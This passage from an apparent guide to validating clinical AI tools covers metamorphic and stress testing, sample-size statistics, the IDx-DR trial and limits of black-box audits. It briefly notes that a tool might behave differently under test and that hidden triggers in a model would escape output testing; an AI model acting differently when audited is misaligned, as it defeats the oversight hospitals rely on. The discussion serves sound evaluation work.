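For all the tests so far, someone has to supply the right answers. A metamorphic test instead compares the tool's outputs before and after a known change to the input. Raising a patient's potassium from 4.5 to 6.2 should never change "send to a clinician" to "renew", and changing the patient's name should make no difference. If the tool gives a risk score *f*, *x* is the original record and *x′* is the same record with a change that should not lower the risk, the requirement is:

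*f*(*x′*) ≥ *f*(*x*) − ε

Here ε is a small tolerance that lets testers ignore trivial changes. Testers can run thousands of these comparisons without a physician judging each record, but physicians need to check the expected relationship first.

In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) trained three models to predict heart disease from a public dataset of 303 patients and tested them on 61 of those patients. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.849 to 0.900. The table shows how often each model's predictions broke the expected relationship.

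| Change to the record | Expected effect on risk | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age + 5 years | No decrease | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Blood pressure + 15 | No decrease | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Cholesterol + 30 | No decrease | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| ST depression (an ECG sign) + 1 | No decrease | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Sex swapped | No change | 87% | 64% | 28% |

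These figures may overstate the problem, because some of the expected relationships are doubtful. Men and women of the same age often differ in their risk of heart disease, so a good model might well change its prediction when the patient's sex changes. Doctors had also referred the patients in this dataset for imaging of their heart arteries. A relationship that holds in the general population may weaken or reverse in such a group, as with age and kidney disease in the simulated hospital patients. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the five relationships, and the test was small.

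Wu and colleagues also made every blood-pressure value negative, retrained the models and found that the AUROCs changed by at most 0.007. They present this as a fault that metamorphic testing detected and the AUROC did not reveal. But their software rejected the negative values as physically impossible, so it never ran the blood-pressure test on the faulty models. An ordinary range check on the inputs would have found the same fault.

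False alarms are also a problem with text, because a reworded sentence may mean something slightly different, and a different answer could then be correct. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 relationships from earlier research, used 36 of them to run 561,297 groups of tests on three language models, and found that false alarms caused by ambiguous language remain a major challenge.

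A tool can also pass every metamorphic test and still be useless. For example, one that answers "renew" to everything will give the same answer when a patient's name changes. Metamorphic tests can therefore add to tests against a reference standard but can't replace them.

### Changing the wording of patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models that advise patients. They used 61 questions from a cancer dataset and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit, leaving out cases where the patient's gender mattered medically. They made nine altered versions of each message. One swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one made the patient sound uncertain, and one used more colourful language. The other five added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put everything in lower or upper case.

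Four models, including GPT-4, replied to each version. One of them, Llama-3-8B, also extracted from every reply whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. Because a language model can reply differently to the same message, the researchers also reran the original messages and counted only the changes beyond that variation.

Every alteration made the models change their advice about managing at home more often, by between 5.4 percentage points for upper-case text and 12.9 for colourful language. The models also wrongly told more patients to manage at home, by between 1.8 and 5.9 points. Overall accuracy did not change, so other answers must have improved by about as much. A hospital that checked only average accuracy would have missed the increase in wrong advice to manage at home. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

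In a separate test on 1,333 cases, Gourabathina and colleagues measured whether the models reached the right diagnosis from a written case or a simulated conversation. Here accuracy did fall, by about 7 percentage points on average. The study's main weakness is that it used Llama-3-8B both to write four of the alterations and to extract the advice. The researchers checked samples of this work by hand, but some apparent changes in advice may still be Llama-3-8B's mistakes.

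A successor study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with physicians on the same three decisions. Its benchmark had 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases. Ten physicians judged 2,454 of those versions, and none saw two versions of the same case. The reference standard was the majority answer of three physicians on the original version.

GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original versions, and individual physicians were right 90.5% of the time. But colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points. To check that the alterations had not changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over four alterations.

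| Model | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians' accuracy barely changed on these cases, partly because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians' majority answer did not change. The differences between the models are more informative. MedGemma was the least accurate on the original versions but one of the most stable, so a hospital that chose a model by its accuracy on cleanly written text could pick one that did worse on real messages. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more stable.

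The errors also differed in direction, with the alterations leading models to recommend less care in the 2025 study. In the 2026 study, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the alterations often made them more likely to do so. A hospital therefore can't assume that a tool will err towards caution when the wording changes, and needs to test the tool it plans to use. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) also found that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients tell their stories in their own words.

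People can be sensitive to presentation too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students judged some cases in their original form and others as AI-written conversations or summaries. Their advice changed about 20% more than the models' did. The conversion may have left out medical facts, in which case the students were right to change their advice. Testers should have clinicians compare a sample of altered inputs with the originals before counting a different answer as the tool's error.

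### Stress tests

A stress test uses deliberately difficult, altered or unusual inputs. For the renewal tool, these might include a faded scan, a record several hundred pages long, or two letters that give different doses. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robustness to natural variation, such as a different microscope or camera, from robustness to changes designed to fool the model. A hospital will encounter natural variation every day. Before the Google eye-disease system reached the clinic in Thailand, testers could have darkened a set of photographs, and they would probably have discovered that the system could not grade many of them.

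The right response to a bad input may be to refuse it. If a potassium result is unreadable, the renewal tool should send the request to a clinician, so testers need to decide in advance which inputs it should answer and which it should refer. They should also report stress-test results separately, because a score on 200 unusually difficult records doesn't estimate how the tool will perform on ordinary ones.

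Stability scores can also be misleading. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) describes models that scored well on stability even though their ability to do the task had collapsed. It also reports that extra training on medical material made models' logic less stable, so a vendor's description of a model as "medical" does not replace these tests.

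### Shortcuts

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass any number of tests on data where the shortcut works. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) describes a neural network trained on X-rays from two US institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from the first institution showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the second. A network could identify an X-ray's institution almost perfectly. Ranking every X-ray from the first institution above every X-ray from the second would have given an AUROC of 0.86 without any medical knowledge.

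The pneumonia model had an AUROC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Testing its outputs on outside data revealed the problem, which a larger random sample from the original institutions would not have done. Scoring each institution separately might have given a warning, because knowing the institution doesn't help to rank patients within it.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a more extreme case. Developers had often taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Models trained on such data had nearly perfect AUROCs on held-out images from the same collections, but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The researchers then looked for the cause with explanation methods, which pointed to features such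 as text markers on the images and the position of patients' shoulders. Testing on outside images was enough to reject the models, but the explanations helped show what was wrong with the data.

### Hidden strata

A stratum is hidden when the test data have no label for it. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for untreated cases, where detection matters most.

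Output tests revealed this failure only after the researchers had labelled the drains. Data from another hospital might not have revealed it, because most patients with a collapsed lung there could also have had drains. Testers therefore need clinicians to suggest which strata could matter, including those based on traits that are seldom recorded, such as skin colour, which can affect pulse oximeter readings. Testers can also read through the tool's errors and look for something the patients have in common.

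### Underspecification

Underspecification occurs when the training data and the standard test can't distinguish between models that will behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained several copies of the same model, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored about the same on the standard test. But the accuracy of copies of an eye-disease model varied considerably more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

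Here too, output tests found the differences, but only with inputs unlike those in the standard test. Results for one copy of a model are therefore not good evidence about another, even if the vendor used the same data and design. If the vendor retrains the renewal tool, the hospital should repeat the threshold, metamorphic and stress tests as well as the test of average accuracy. These methods are unlikely to find a trigger deliberately hidden in a model, because a tester would have to guess it.

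### Recent evidence from external validation

More recent tools also lose accuracy in new settings. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) describes an FDA-cleared tool from Aidoc that flags neck fractures on CT scans. Its sensitivity was about 90% in one large study but about 55% in a later evaluation in ordinary use. The two evaluations may have differed in their patients, scanners or criteria for a fracture, and the review doesn't report how much each contributed to the gap. Output tests found the gap, but only after the tool was in use.

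Other tools have performed better on external data. Kumar and colleagues report that a model for detecting narrowing of the spinal canal had a sensitivity of 97% for central canal narrowing on 150 MRI scans from outside its development data, compared with 79% for the average radiologist. A model that locates slipped discs fell between these two examples. The average overlap between its outlines and the correct ones was 0.82 on internal data and 0.70 on external data, where 1 is a perfect match.

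Kumar and colleagues gave priority to high-impact studies and FDA-approved systems, so their review can't show how often tools fail in new settings. The review of acute kidney injury models described earlier is better evidence that some loss of performance is common. A hospital can't predict from either review how much performance its own tool will lose, so it needs to test the tool on its own recent records, divided into the strata its clinicians consider important.

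### What a coverage report should list

A coverage report shows the hospital which parts of the intended use the testers examined. For each stratum, it should give the number of records, the number of target cases among them, and the share of expected requests. The invented figures below are for one factor in the renewal tool's report.

| eGFR | Share of expected requests | Records tested | Requests needing review | Caught by the tool |
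|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or above | 80% | 400 | 60 | 58 (97%) |
| 30–59 | 17% | 300 | 90 | 86 (96%) |
| Below 30 | 2% | 200 | 150 | 129 (86%) |
| No recent result | 1% | 100 | 100 | 97 (97%) |

The tool's sensitivity is about 96% when weighted by the expected requests, but only 86% among patients with the poorest kidney function, which the overall figure doesn't show. The report should have similar tables for age, sex, drug, source of the record and any other factor clinicians consider relevant. It should also list the combinations of factors the testers covered, and give the results of the threshold, metamorphic and stress tests separately.

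Testers should list the records they excluded, with a count and a reason for each exclusion. If they removed 60 records because the scans were unreadable, the results don't apply to unreadable scans, which the tool will still receive in use. The hospital should ask what the tool did with those 60 records. If the tool referred them all, the exclusion did little harm, but if it renewed half of them, the reported accuracy is too high.

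The report should also list the known gaps, such as "no patients with a kidney transplant", "only four records in Spanish" or "no combinations of three factors tested". A stratum with four records belongs on this list even if the tool got all four right. Until the vendor has tested enough patients from an under-tested group, the hospital can set the scope check to send their requests to a clinician.

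## How many test cases are enough

Four correct answers out of four are weak evidence. A tool that fails on one record in ten would get all four right about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The number of cases a hospital needs depends on how low a failure rate it wants to establish and how often the important cases occur.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tool fails on a share *p* of cases, and testers give it *n* independent cases. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, they look for the *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

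(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
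| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death. Fifty such operations are compatible with a death rate as high as 6%. The 250 reviewed cases in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot could at best show a failure rate below 1.2%.

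One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. Testing only the minimum number of cases is therefore risky even for a good tool. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 cases, a tool that fails once in 10,000 is ten times better than required, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases. If the testers plan for 4,750 cases and allow one failure, they can still rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the same tool passes 92% of the time. They have to choose the plan before testing, because adding cases only after a failure makes a bad tool more likely to pass.

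### What the rule assumes

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent, that they resemble those the tool will handle in practice, that the testers score them correctly and that the tool stays the same.

Repeated runs break the first assumption. Suppose testers run the renewal tool ten times on each of 300 records and see no unsafe renewals. If the tool nearly always gives the same answer to the same record, the 3,000 outputs provide little more evidence than one run per record would. The upper bound is then close to 1%, not 0.1%. Ten records from one patient, or a hundred letters from one clinic's template, cause a milder version of the same problem.

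*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) emphasizes that test cases must be statistically representative of those in use. If a tool handles 3,000 records from patients under 65 without error, that is little evidence of how it will perform on patients over 80. Stress tests don't count towards the 3,000 either, because their cases aren't representative of normal use.

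Scoring errors weaken the bound. If the reviewing physicians overlook half of the unsafe renewals, finding none in 3,000 records shows only that the rate is below 2 in 1,000. If the vendor changes the model after a failure, the count starts again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

The bound can also mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation, because a cautiously high false-positive rate can understate the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using that figure, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%, compared with about 5% using the paper's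 best estimate of the false-positive rate.

Adding up the bounds for each step of a tool also overstates the risk. Suppose five steps each pass a separate test of 3,000 cases without a failure, so that each failure rate has an upper bound of 0.1%. Adding the five bounds gives 0.5%, but all five rates are unlikely to be near their upper bounds at once. If the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in any of the five tests depends on the sum of the five failure rates, so the bound on that sum is still about 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures compounds their pessimism in this way.

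### Precision, prevalence and strata

When a tool makes some errors, as most do, testers need to estimate its error rate with a confidence interval. If a screening tool catches 95 of 100 people who have a disease, its estimated sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to 98%. At the lower end, it would miss about 11 in 100 people with the disease instead of 5. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases, so catching 380 of 400 people would give an interval from about 92% to 97%.

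These counts include only people with the disease, who may be rare. If 2% of those screened have it, testers need to examine about 5,000 people to find 100 cases and about 20,000 to find 400. They will also examine far more people without the disease than they need to estimate specificity precisely.

Prevalence also affects how often a positive result is right. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, an AI tool for detecting diabetic eye disease had a specificity of 99.7%, but only 71.4% of its positive results were correct. Those figures imply that fewer than 1% of the people tested had disease serious enough to refer, so a few false alarms made up a large share of the positives.

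Each subgroup the hospital wants to report separately needs its own cases. If a group makes up 5% of patients and 2% of that group has the disease, a random sample would have to include 100,000 patients to find 100 cases in the group. Recruiting directly from the group would reduce that number to 5,000. Testers can also recruit people at high risk of the disease, but their disease may be more advanced and easier to detect, which would make the tool's sensitivity look too high.

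Testing more strata also produces more false alarms about the tool. If testers calculate a 95% interval for each of ten independent strata, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Before seeing the results, a hospital should therefore name the few strata that can decide whether the tool passes, and it should treat surprises in the others as reasons for a new test.

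### Setting acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is a threshold, set before testing, that the results must meet. The simplest kind is a fixed number, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%. The hospital has to say whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must reach it. A tool that catches 95 of 100 cases passes on the estimate but fails on the interval, whose lower end is 89%. A tool that catches 190 of 200 passes on both.

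Fixed accuracy thresholds are hard to justify. Even diabetic retinopathy screening, which is heavily studied, has no universally accepted threshold, according to *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*. The British Diabetic Association asks for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* reports an Oslo pilot in which an AI system detected disease that needed referral with a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 83.0%. The system met the sensitivity standard but gave too many false alarms to meet the specificity standard. Whether it would be useful depends on how many unnecessary referrals the local eye clinic can handle.

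A non-inferiority criterion compares the tool with clinicians and allows it to be worse by no more than a stated margin. Suppose 400 renewal requests need review. Individual physicians catch 372 and the tool catches 368, so the tool is 1 percentage point worse. If the tool catches 16 that the physicians miss and misses 20 that they catch, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.9 points worse to 1.9 points better. The tool passes if the margin is 5 points and fails if it is 3. The margin therefore needs a clinical justification before anyone knows the result.

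The comparison can also set a low standard. Earlier studies found that ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes in person detected between 33% and 73% of the diabetic eye disease that expert graders found in photographs. A tool could match the lowest of those results and still miss most of the disease. Repeated comparisons can lower the standard further. If each of five successive versions is allowed to be 3 points worse than the one before, the tool could lose 15 points in total.

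Neither approach is enough if it counts together errors that do very different amounts of harm. The invented results below compare two versions of the renewal tool on the same 10,000 requests. A severe error is a renewal that could put the patient in hospital.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 498 | 260 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 97% |

The new version is more accurate but makes 20 times as many severe errors. Both versions would meet a 95% accuracy criterion, and the update would also meet a rule that accuracy must not fall. If the hospital separately limits severe errors to 1 in 1,000 requests, the old version passes, because its upper bound is about 0.6 in 1,000, and the new version fails at 4 in 1,000. The hospital can then set a looser limit for minor errors based on how many extra reviews its clinicians can handle.

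### The IDx-DR trial

A 2017 trial of IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, applied fixed criteria. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and tells primary-care staff whether the patient has more than mild disease, without a clinician reading the images. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary-care practices (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). The company that made the system paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and denied the company access to it and to the results until the trial ended.

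Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes. Three expert readers at a specialist centre, who did not see the system's answers, graded these images by majority vote.

The researchers set two criteria in advance, with advice from the FDA, and the system had to meet both. The results had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each with a one-sided 2.5% risk of a false pass. Assuming true values of 85% and 82.5%, the researchers needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. Partway through the study, they began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough people with the disease, and they corrected the specificity for this change.

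The system caught 173 of 198 people with more than mild disease. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2% (interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its corrected specificity was 90.7% (interval 88.3% to 92.7%), so it met both criteria. Abràmoff and colleagues also say it exceeded a sensitivity endpoint of 85%. The estimate did, but its interval extends well below 85%, so the trial ruled out a sensitivity of 75% or lower but not one below 85%. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, where the experts graded the same images that the software received.

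The main results leave out 33 people (about 4% of those with a complete reference grading) whose images the system classed as too poor to grade. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease. The table shows the uncorrected results recalculated with all 33 included.

| Treatment of the 33 ungradable cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
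| Count them as failures | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |
| Refer them all to an eye specialist | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |

Referring them all protects patients if the clinic makes the referrals and the patients go. Another 40 people had no complete reference grading. When the researchers assumed that the system was wrong about all 40, its sensitivity fell to 80.7% and its specificity to 89.8%, which still met the criteria.

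The trial's estimates were much less precise for some kinds of disease. The system identified 16 of the 19 people whose scans showed macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), or 84%, with a confidence interval of 60% to 97%.

### Later evidence on autonomous eye screening

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, and later studies give it more mixed support than the trial did. Poor image quality has been a persistent problem. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that sensitivity and specificity both fell significantly when the researchers counted patients without usable images. Unusable images were more likely in patients who were older or had cataracts or small pupils. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, another company's system could not grade 20.9% of 4,537 patients for retinopathy, while human graders could not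 grade 13.1%.

Refusing fewer images does not necessarily make a system better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a system that accepted 99.5% of images at an Indian health centre, including most of those graders considered unreadable. It caught 99.6% of retinopathy but only 26.5% of macular oedema, which also threatens sight.

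The reference standard affected the results too. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, reports a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another, with the same software and patients.

Some evidence suggests benefits beyond accuracy. In a randomised trial described in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%. The meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* found that more patients attended follow-up appointments after AI screening, although the studies lacked data on ungradable images. However, most of the research still measures accuracy rather than patient outcomes, as *A Roadmap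 for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes.

Developers still run trials with criteria fixed in advance. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new preregistered study that IDx-DR's maker ran at eight practices in 2023, when it paired an improved system with a handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. The new camera changed the inputs, so the old results could not be assumed to apply.

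### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

A trial of 900 people can rule out a sensitivity of 75%, but engineers have asked for failure rates in aircraft-control software so low that no feasible test could confirm them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

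Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command-and-control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Engineers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the rare ones that remain take much longer to appear.

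They also calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about the software should, after any period without a failure, expect an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. By the same reasoning, 3,000 renewals without a failure would leave about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run and check each test in a tenth of a second, they could test even a one-in-a-billion requirement in about 16 days. Many clinical tools fit this description, since a patient might request a renewal only every few months and a computer could process millions of old records quickly. But someone must determine the right answer for each record. At two minutes a record, a physician would need 1,000 hours to judge 30,000 records, and 100,000 hours, or more than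 50 working years, to judge 3 million.

The judgements would also have to be very accurate. If physicians misjudge 1 record in 1,000, they will score about 30 of 30,000 records wrongly, while a tool that fails once in 10,000 will make about three real errors. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make the same point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers allow much longer tests, but doubts remain about whether the answers were scored correctly. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that other writers had attributed to them. The reliability that testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence it is feasible to collect.

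### Which clinical tasks need such rates

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does, how often the tool acts, whether anyone can catch the mistake, and what happens without the tool. Eye screening can tolerate a fairly high miss rate because retinopathy usually develops slowly, patients should return each year, and fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended examinations. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgery fails quite often.

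Prescription renewal needs stricter testing because it happens on a large scale. If 1 in 10,000 renewals caused serious harm, a hospital handling 20,000 a year would expect two such cases a year, and a national service handling 10 million would expect 1,000. A hospital could reasonably aim to rule out a serious-harm rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher before it lets the tool act alone, then keep checking a sample of renewals to see whether the true rate is much lower.

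The hardest cases are devices that act continuously without review. A pump that adjusted a patient's insulin every five minutes would make about 105,000 decisions a year. If one decision in a million were dangerous, roughly one patient in ten would experience one each year. Testing the model's outputs could not realistically show that dangerous decisions were rare enough for the pump to be safe. The British nuclear industry faced a similar problem and adopted a guideline that nobody could assume a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so designers had to add separate protection. For the pump, that protection could be a simple circuit that caps the dose whatever the model recommends.

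### Counting earlier evidence

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new tests needed, sometimes greatly. Winkler and colleagues use the example of a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. But the old agent caused them in only 0.15% of patients, and a radiologist might think it 95% likely that the new agent's rate was below 0.75%. Combining that belief with the results from the 167 patients gives an upper bound of 0.11%, about one-sixteenth as high.

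Most of that reduction comes from the radiologist's belief, so it is only as good as the reasons for thinking the two agents are alike. For software, those reasons are often poor. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose earlier products all met their reliability targets. Someone with no other information should assign a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next product meeting its target, where *n* is the number of earlier products. Five successes give 6/7, or about 86%, which is far too low to support a claim about rare failures.

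Test results for the same version of the same tool are much better evidence. In one form of the calculation that Winkler and colleagues discuss, earlier evidence worth *b* clean cases changes the bound from 3/*n* to about 3/(*n* + *b*). Suppose the renewal tool had no severe errors in 4,000 cases at other hospitals. This hospital counts each of those cases as half a case because its own patients are somewhat different, so *b* is 2,000. It then needs 1,000 clean cases of its own, instead of 3,000, to rule out a severe error rate of 1 in 1,000.

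The discount of one half is a judgement, and a vendor will prefer a smaller one. The hospital should therefore set the discount before seeing its own results, and show how the bound changes with other discounts. If it counted each outside case as a quarter of a case, the bound would be 1.5 in 1,000, and if it ignored outside cases, the bound would be 3 in 1,000. The hospital should not count results from an earlier version, general medical benchmarks, or cases that nobody scored against a reference standard.

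## What inspecting the model can reveal that output tests miss

If a tool makes no errors on 3,000 test records, testers can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate for similar records. The test doesn't show why the tool gave its answers, or how it would respond to a record unlike any of the 3,000. Testers who could examine the model's weights and activations might learn more about both, depending on the fault and on how well today's inspection methods work.

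### The case against relying on black-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They were thinking largely of general-purpose models, which accept almost any input. Their objections are weaker for a bounded task with recorded steps, but some still apply.

A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and without further assumptions, testing some of them can't guarantee anything about the rest. Testers therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and they can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. For a bounded task, the hospital can draw its test records at random from real requests. It can then put an upper bound on the average failure rate for such requests, but not on how bad a single result could be.

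Sometimes testers can try every input. The factors in the earlier pairwise table have 1,024 combinations. If the step that recommends "renew" or "send to a clinician" received only those coded values, testers could run every combination. A physician who spent two minutes on each could supply the right answers in about 34 hours. Testers can't try every possible free-text note, so the objection still holds for the steps that read them.

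Testers with only black-box access to a whole system also can't study its parts, such as a filter that blocks certain inputs. If the renewal tool's scope check refuses every kidney-transplant patient, the hospital can't learn how the model behind the check would handle them. This becomes dangerous if the vendor later loosens the check. Recording the tool's steps largely solves this problem, provided that the vendor lets testers run each step separately.

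Casper and colleagues also warn that results depend on the queries testers choose. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased. Random sampling and acceptance criteria fixed in advance leave less room for a misleading choice, but they don't help with a subgroup nobody thought of, such as the collapsed-lung patients who already had chest drains.

Finally, output tests offer little guidance on how to fix a model. A developer can train the model on the cases it got wrong, but the underlying problem may remain. This limitation matters more to the vendor than to the hospital, which can narrow the tool's scope or reject it.

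### Why black-box access is still the minimum

Cen and Alur, who treat black-box access as the minimum, add that models are better suited to such tests than people are. They argue that human recruiters could easily hide their real preferences in an audit, while a model gives the answers it would give in practice. This holds only if the vendor supplies the same version for testing and for use, and if the tool doesn't behave differently under test. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

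They treat an audit as a statistical test, so the auditor must choose a starting presumption. If the hospital presumes that the renewal tool is safe until evidence shows otherwise, the vendor gains by releasing as little as possible. If the hospital presumes that the tool is unsafe, the vendor has a reason to offer more records and, if those don't settle the question, more access. Using the rule of three amounts to presuming that the tool is unsafe, because a small test leaves a high upper bound on the failure rate.

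Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need full access to a developer's process, even when black-box access isn't enough. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access when an audit requires more scrutiny. They suggest protecting trade secrets by having auditors work on the developer's premises or run analyses through an interface that doesn't release the weights. Few hospitals have staff who could use such access, so specialist auditors would probably do the work.

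### Hazards missing from a model's answers

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internals contain information missing from its answers, and whether researchers can use that information to correct the answers. The study used 400 short patient cases. A physician wrote half, and the rest were real, de-identified messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 cases described a hazard requiring action, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and the other 256 were benign.

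The researchers gave the vignettes to two language models with roughly 8 billion weights each. Steerling-8B caught 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), and Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 (45%).

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the physicians' verdict from Qwen's activations, the values computed inside the model. They trained a separate probe for each of Qwen's 28 layers, the successive stages of its calculation. They used four-fifths of the vignettes for training and the rest for testing, rotating the split until they had tested every vignette. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, so it nearly always ranked a hazard above a benign message.

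Basu and colleagues subtract a sensitivity of 45% from an AUROC of 98% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But the two figures measure different things, because sensitivity depends on a single cut-off, while AUROC measures ranking across all cut-offs. A classifier could rank every hazard above every benign message and still catch only 45% of the hazards if its cut-off were too high.

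Comparing accuracy is fairer. The best probe was 96% accurate, and Qwen's answers were 70% accurate. This comparison still favours the probe, because it was trained on the physicians' verdicts on 320 vignettes, while Qwen had only a general instruction.

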